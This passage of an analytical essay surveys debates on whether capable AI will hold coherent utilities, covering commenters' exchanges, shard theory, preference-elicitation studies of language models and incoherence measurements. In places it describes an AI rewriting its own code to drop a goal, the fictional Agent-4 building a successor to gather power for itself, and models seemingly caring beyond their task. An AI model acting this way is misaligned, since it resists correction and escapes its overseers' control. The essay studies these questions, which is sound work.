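Byrnes answered that some preferences about histories carry over to successors. If an AI wants the world to keep some property at all times, it has as much reason to pass this preference on to its successor as it would a preference about the year 2100. In the sale example, suppose the system loses 100 if anyone ever deceives the customer. It gains nothing by building a dishonest assistant, even though its preference is about a history. Under the successor argument, then, whether a preference carries over depends on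 whether it is about the agent's own acts or about what happens in the world, and preferences about histories can be of either kind.

Byrnes was less sure about wanting to be a good friend, which does refer to the agent itself. He suggested that people's notion of responsibility might cover this, because you would still be a bad friend if you built a robot that killed your friend. He admitted that the notion might have loopholes or not survive careful philosophical thought. The commenter agreed that it could provide a lot of stability, but thought the versions with fewer loopholes looked more like goals about consequences.

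### Whether Yudkowsky holds the second claim

Byrnes had also written that Yudkowsky and some others seem to expect pure consequentialism, at least as a strong default. The commenter thought this was unfair, because Yudkowsky usually says what his imaginary agents want before he calls them incoherent. For example, Yudkowsky stipulates that Robert, the hospital administrator, cares only about how many lives he saves. When discussing the Allais paradox, Yudkowsky even allows that someone could value the comfortable feeling of certainty while making a decision. He says this is mathematically acceptable, though an odd thing to care about most when millions of dollars or human lives are at stake.

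That passage counts against reading *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* as an argument for the second claim. The feeling happens during the decision and may have no lasting effect. Byrnes wasn't persuaded about Yudkowsky's overall view, and pointed out that some devoted readers had come away with the wrong impression. But he added a caveat to his essay and stopped making the claim.

A second commenter went further and said that Yudkowsky thinks smart AI systems will have utility functions over whole histories of the universe. On this account, a system's thinking will work roughly this way, even if it is messy at first, so the function is more than an observer's summary. The commenter conceded that coherence arguments don't show that a system will think this way and that nobody had explained the missing step well.

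This commenter also challenged Byrnes to write down how an AI with a mixture of motives would make decisions. It isn't enough to say that the AI will use one utility function in some situations and another in the rest. Suppose an AI maximises u₁ on weekdays and u₂ at weekends. Spending a weekend on u₁ would add 5 to u₁, spending it on u₂ would add 1 to u₁, and rewriting its own code would reduce u₁ by 1. On Friday the AI is still maximising u₁, so it compares 5 − 1 = 4 with 1 and rewrites itself to ignore u₂.

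A single utility function over histories avoids this problem. If the AI's utility is u₁ for weekdays plus u₂ for weekends, then on Friday it already judges the coming weekend by u₂, so the rewrite would lower its utility. Byrnes replied that any such mixture can be combined into one function this way, and agreed that he hadn't written one down. The commenter still worried that the function Byrnes needs might be complicated, in which case training would be unlikely to produce it.

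If this second commenter is right about Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky and Byrnes agree that the second claim doesn't follow from being smart. They disagree about which functions of histories are simple enough to learn and would make an AI safe. Simplicity doesn't settle that question in favour of functions of states, since recording whether something has happened takes only one bit of memory.

### Values that depend on the situation

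All of this assumes that a capable system will end up with a fairly fixed set of preferences. In 2023 another writer argued against *strong coherence*, their term for a system choosing actions to maximise the expected value of a single, unchanging utility function over states. They thought that no animal has this property, that machine learning is unlikely to produce it, and that it might be unnatural for any general intelligence in our universe.

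The alternative comes from *shard theory*, Turner and Quintin Pope's account of how learning produces values. On this account, values are influences on decisions, each activated by particular situations. Training strengthens an influence when acting on it leads to reward. A learned system then does whatever has tended to work in similar situations, without comparing every action by a single standard.

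The writer's main evidence was evolution. Natural selection favoured mammals that left more descendants, yet mammals seem to value friendship, play and love for their own sake rather than as means to having descendants. This is good evidence that selecting for one result can produce an agent that wants many other things. It is less relevant to the difference between states and histories, because an agent can value being safe or being among friends in the way the second claim describes.

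One reply was that a superintelligent system would turn its mess of context-dependent influences into something more like a utility function, in order to get more of what it wants. The writer said this assumed the conclusion. The pressure Grace described would act on such a system wherever its influences conflict. But influences can depend on context without conflicting, as with the agent that values red balls more on Tuesdays. Someone who is formal at work and tells jokes at home has a reason to change only if they also want to be the same everywhere.

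The writer would not take a pill that turned them into a maximiser of a simple utility function, and asked whether readers would. Another commenter objected that agents that refuse to change themselves can still build something else that maximises a fixed function, and that humans might be doing so now. The writer answered that people don't know how to design such a machine, and can only produce intelligent systems through training, which doesn't yield maximisers. The commenter replied that anyone determined enough could put a trained mind inside a program that keeps generating plans, evaluates them by a fixed rule and carries out the best. That would be inefficient and usually a very bad idea, but it doesn't seem impossible.

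*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, describes a case in between. An AI called Agent-4 has many conflicting habits and can't tell which of its preferences are its real goals. It postpones the question and builds a successor whose only aim is to make the world safe for Agent-4, partly by gathering power and resources. If a story like this is possible, an agent can seek power even if the second claim is false and its preferences are incomplete. It only has to expect that it will want more options later, whatever it decides it wants.

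### What language models choose when asked

People began making these arguments before the AI systems they concern existed, but researchers can now question real models. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether large language models' choices fit a utility function, and whether the fit improves as models become more capable.

The researchers wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, on subjects ranging from money to human lives to the treatment of AI systems. They showed a model two descriptions at a time and asked which it preferred. They asked each question several times and in both orders, because models often choose whichever option comes first. If a model always chooses the first option, it chooses each outcome half the time, which the researchers treated as indifference.

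They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the formula

P(model prefers x to y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

matched the answers as closely as possible. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference into a probability. For example, if x is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model should prefer x about 92% of the time.

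More capable models gave more decisive answers, and the formula predicted their answers better. Among the largest models, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a circle fell below 1%. Random answers would form one 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are circles. As models grew, the utility fitted to a lottery came closer to the average utility of its prizes. In open-ended questions, the largest models picked the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

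These results support the first claim on that set of outcomes. The formula describes all 124,750 pairs of the 500 outcomes with only 1,000 numbers. The same outcome appears in hundreds of comparisons, so a model's choices could easily have been inconsistent. Shah's construction, by contrast, gives every history its own number, so it is compatible with any behaviour.

The results of Mazeika and colleagues can't show that a model's preferences depend only on states of the world, because the researchers chose the outcomes. Their question described the options as observations about the state of the world and asked which implied state the model would prefer, so even a model that cared a great deal about how a state comes about would have had to answer in terms of states. Some descriptions also mention events, such as doctors saving people who would otherwise have died. A model that prefers that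 outcome could care about the rescue or about the number of people alive afterwards. To separate these, researchers would need many pairs of options that end in the same state by different routes. A model whose preferences depend only on states would be indifferent between the two options in every such pair.

A good fit doesn't show that a model's preferences are complete, either. The formula can also fit the choices of the person who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album, even if someone adds a dollar to the egg. Suppose the averages are 1 for the egg with the dollar, 0 for the egg alone and 0.5 for the album, and the standard deviations are 0.2 for both versions of the egg and 10 for the album. The formula then predicts that the person will choose the album about half the time against either version of the egg, and will nearly always choose the egg with the dollar over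 the egg alone. No ordinary utility function can represent this pattern, but the formula fits it by treating the album as very noisy.

In the most widely discussed result, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They inferred this rate from the model's choices between saving different numbers of people in different countries, without asking for it directly. The calculation assumed that the utility of saving N people rises with the logarithm of N.

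Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) cast doubt on this kind of result in *Randomness, Not Representation*. In surveys of language models' cultural values, they found that small changes in how a question was presented could change the answers a lot. The values a model expressed on one set of topics also poorly predicted those it expressed on others. They re-examined the comparison of lives too, and argued that much of the apparent inequality came from forcing the model to choose between options it might otherwise have called equal. If that is right, the exchange rates partly measure how a model answers when it has no preference but must choose.

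In October 2025, a blogger who writes as Arctotherium applied the method to newer models in *LLM Exchange Rates Updated* and again found that most of them valued lives very unequally. This shows that the pattern is stable under the same forced choices, but it doesn't answer the objection that the pattern might not persist under a different question. A model's choices between pairs of sentences may also be a poor guide to what it would do as an agent with tools and a task to finish.

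### Whether larger models fail more consistently

A system that had learned to pursue the wrong thing should make the same mistake again and again. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues tried to measure how far models' failures fit that description. They ran models on the same problem many times and divided the error into two parts. *Bias* is how far the average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much the answers scatter around their own average. Their measure is

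incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

It is 0 if a model always gives the same wrong answer, and 1 if its answers are right on average but scattered.

Hägele and colleagues found that, in all the tasks they tried, failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting. The effect of size varied between experiments. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy problems, but were sometimes less coherent on hard ones. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned which point to move towards before they learned to move there reliably. The researchers concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

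This measure of incoherence is the share of a model's error that is random, so it can rise even as the model's answers become more consistent and more accurate. Suppose an older model has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 9, so its incoherence is 9/18 = 0.5. A newer one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3, so its incoherence is 3/4 = 0.75. The newer model counts as less coherent, although its variance is a third as large and its total error has fallen from 18 to 4. A rise in incoherence therefore doesn't show that a model has become worse at pursuing anything.

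It also compares a model's behavior with the right answer rather than with the model's own preferences. An agent that reliably takes the coast road when its designers wanted the motorway has high bias and no variance, whether it values driving on that road or reaching the view at the end. So the experiments bear on whether models pursue something consistently, which an argument for the second claim needs, but they can't show whether what models pursue is a state of the world.

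Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, had earlier asked volunteers to rank animals, people, machines and organisations by how coherent they seemed. They tended to rank the more intelligent ones as less coherent. In a discussion that followed the 2026 paper, one commenter agreed with many of those rankings, saying that Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, and that a student who has just crammed a new theorem knows more mathematics but has not connected the theorem as well to the rest of it. The commenter proposed distinguishing *relative coherence*, which is how well a system coordinates its parts compared with what small rearrangements could achieve, from *absolute coherence*, which is its ability to put many things together towards a task.

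A system could lose relative coherence while gaining absolute coherence, and the commenter thought that only absolute coherence matters much for danger. A nematode worm may be more coherent than a human in the relative sense, but a young civilisation of orcas would be much safer living next to the worm than next to the human. Another participant observed that the survey's questions had also conflated whether something pursues a single well-defined goal with whether it undermines itself. A person with many complicated aims may be bad at pursuing a single goal and still not undermine themselves.

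Others argued that companies will produce absolute coherence because customers want it. A system can't finish a month-long project if its aims change every five minutes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take skilled humans, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its estimates rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Models have become much better at keeping to a task. But a sceptic in the same discussion replied that this is a fact about the whole process of doing the task, and doesn't show that the model used in that process has developed a single goal across all its tasks.

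The sceptic thought that current models mostly try to carry out the instruction in front of them. If they liked completing tasks the way a person might like winning at chess, they would ask for more tasks or seek out situations that provide them, and they generally don't. A researcher who had worked on tests of OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed. The researcher's team had systematically varied the situations to rule out obedience and confusion as explanations, and believed that some of the behaviour made sense only if the models cared about something beyond the current episode. The researcher also expected such preferences to grow as companies train models on tasks that last for weeks, because doing that work well requires attending to what happens later.
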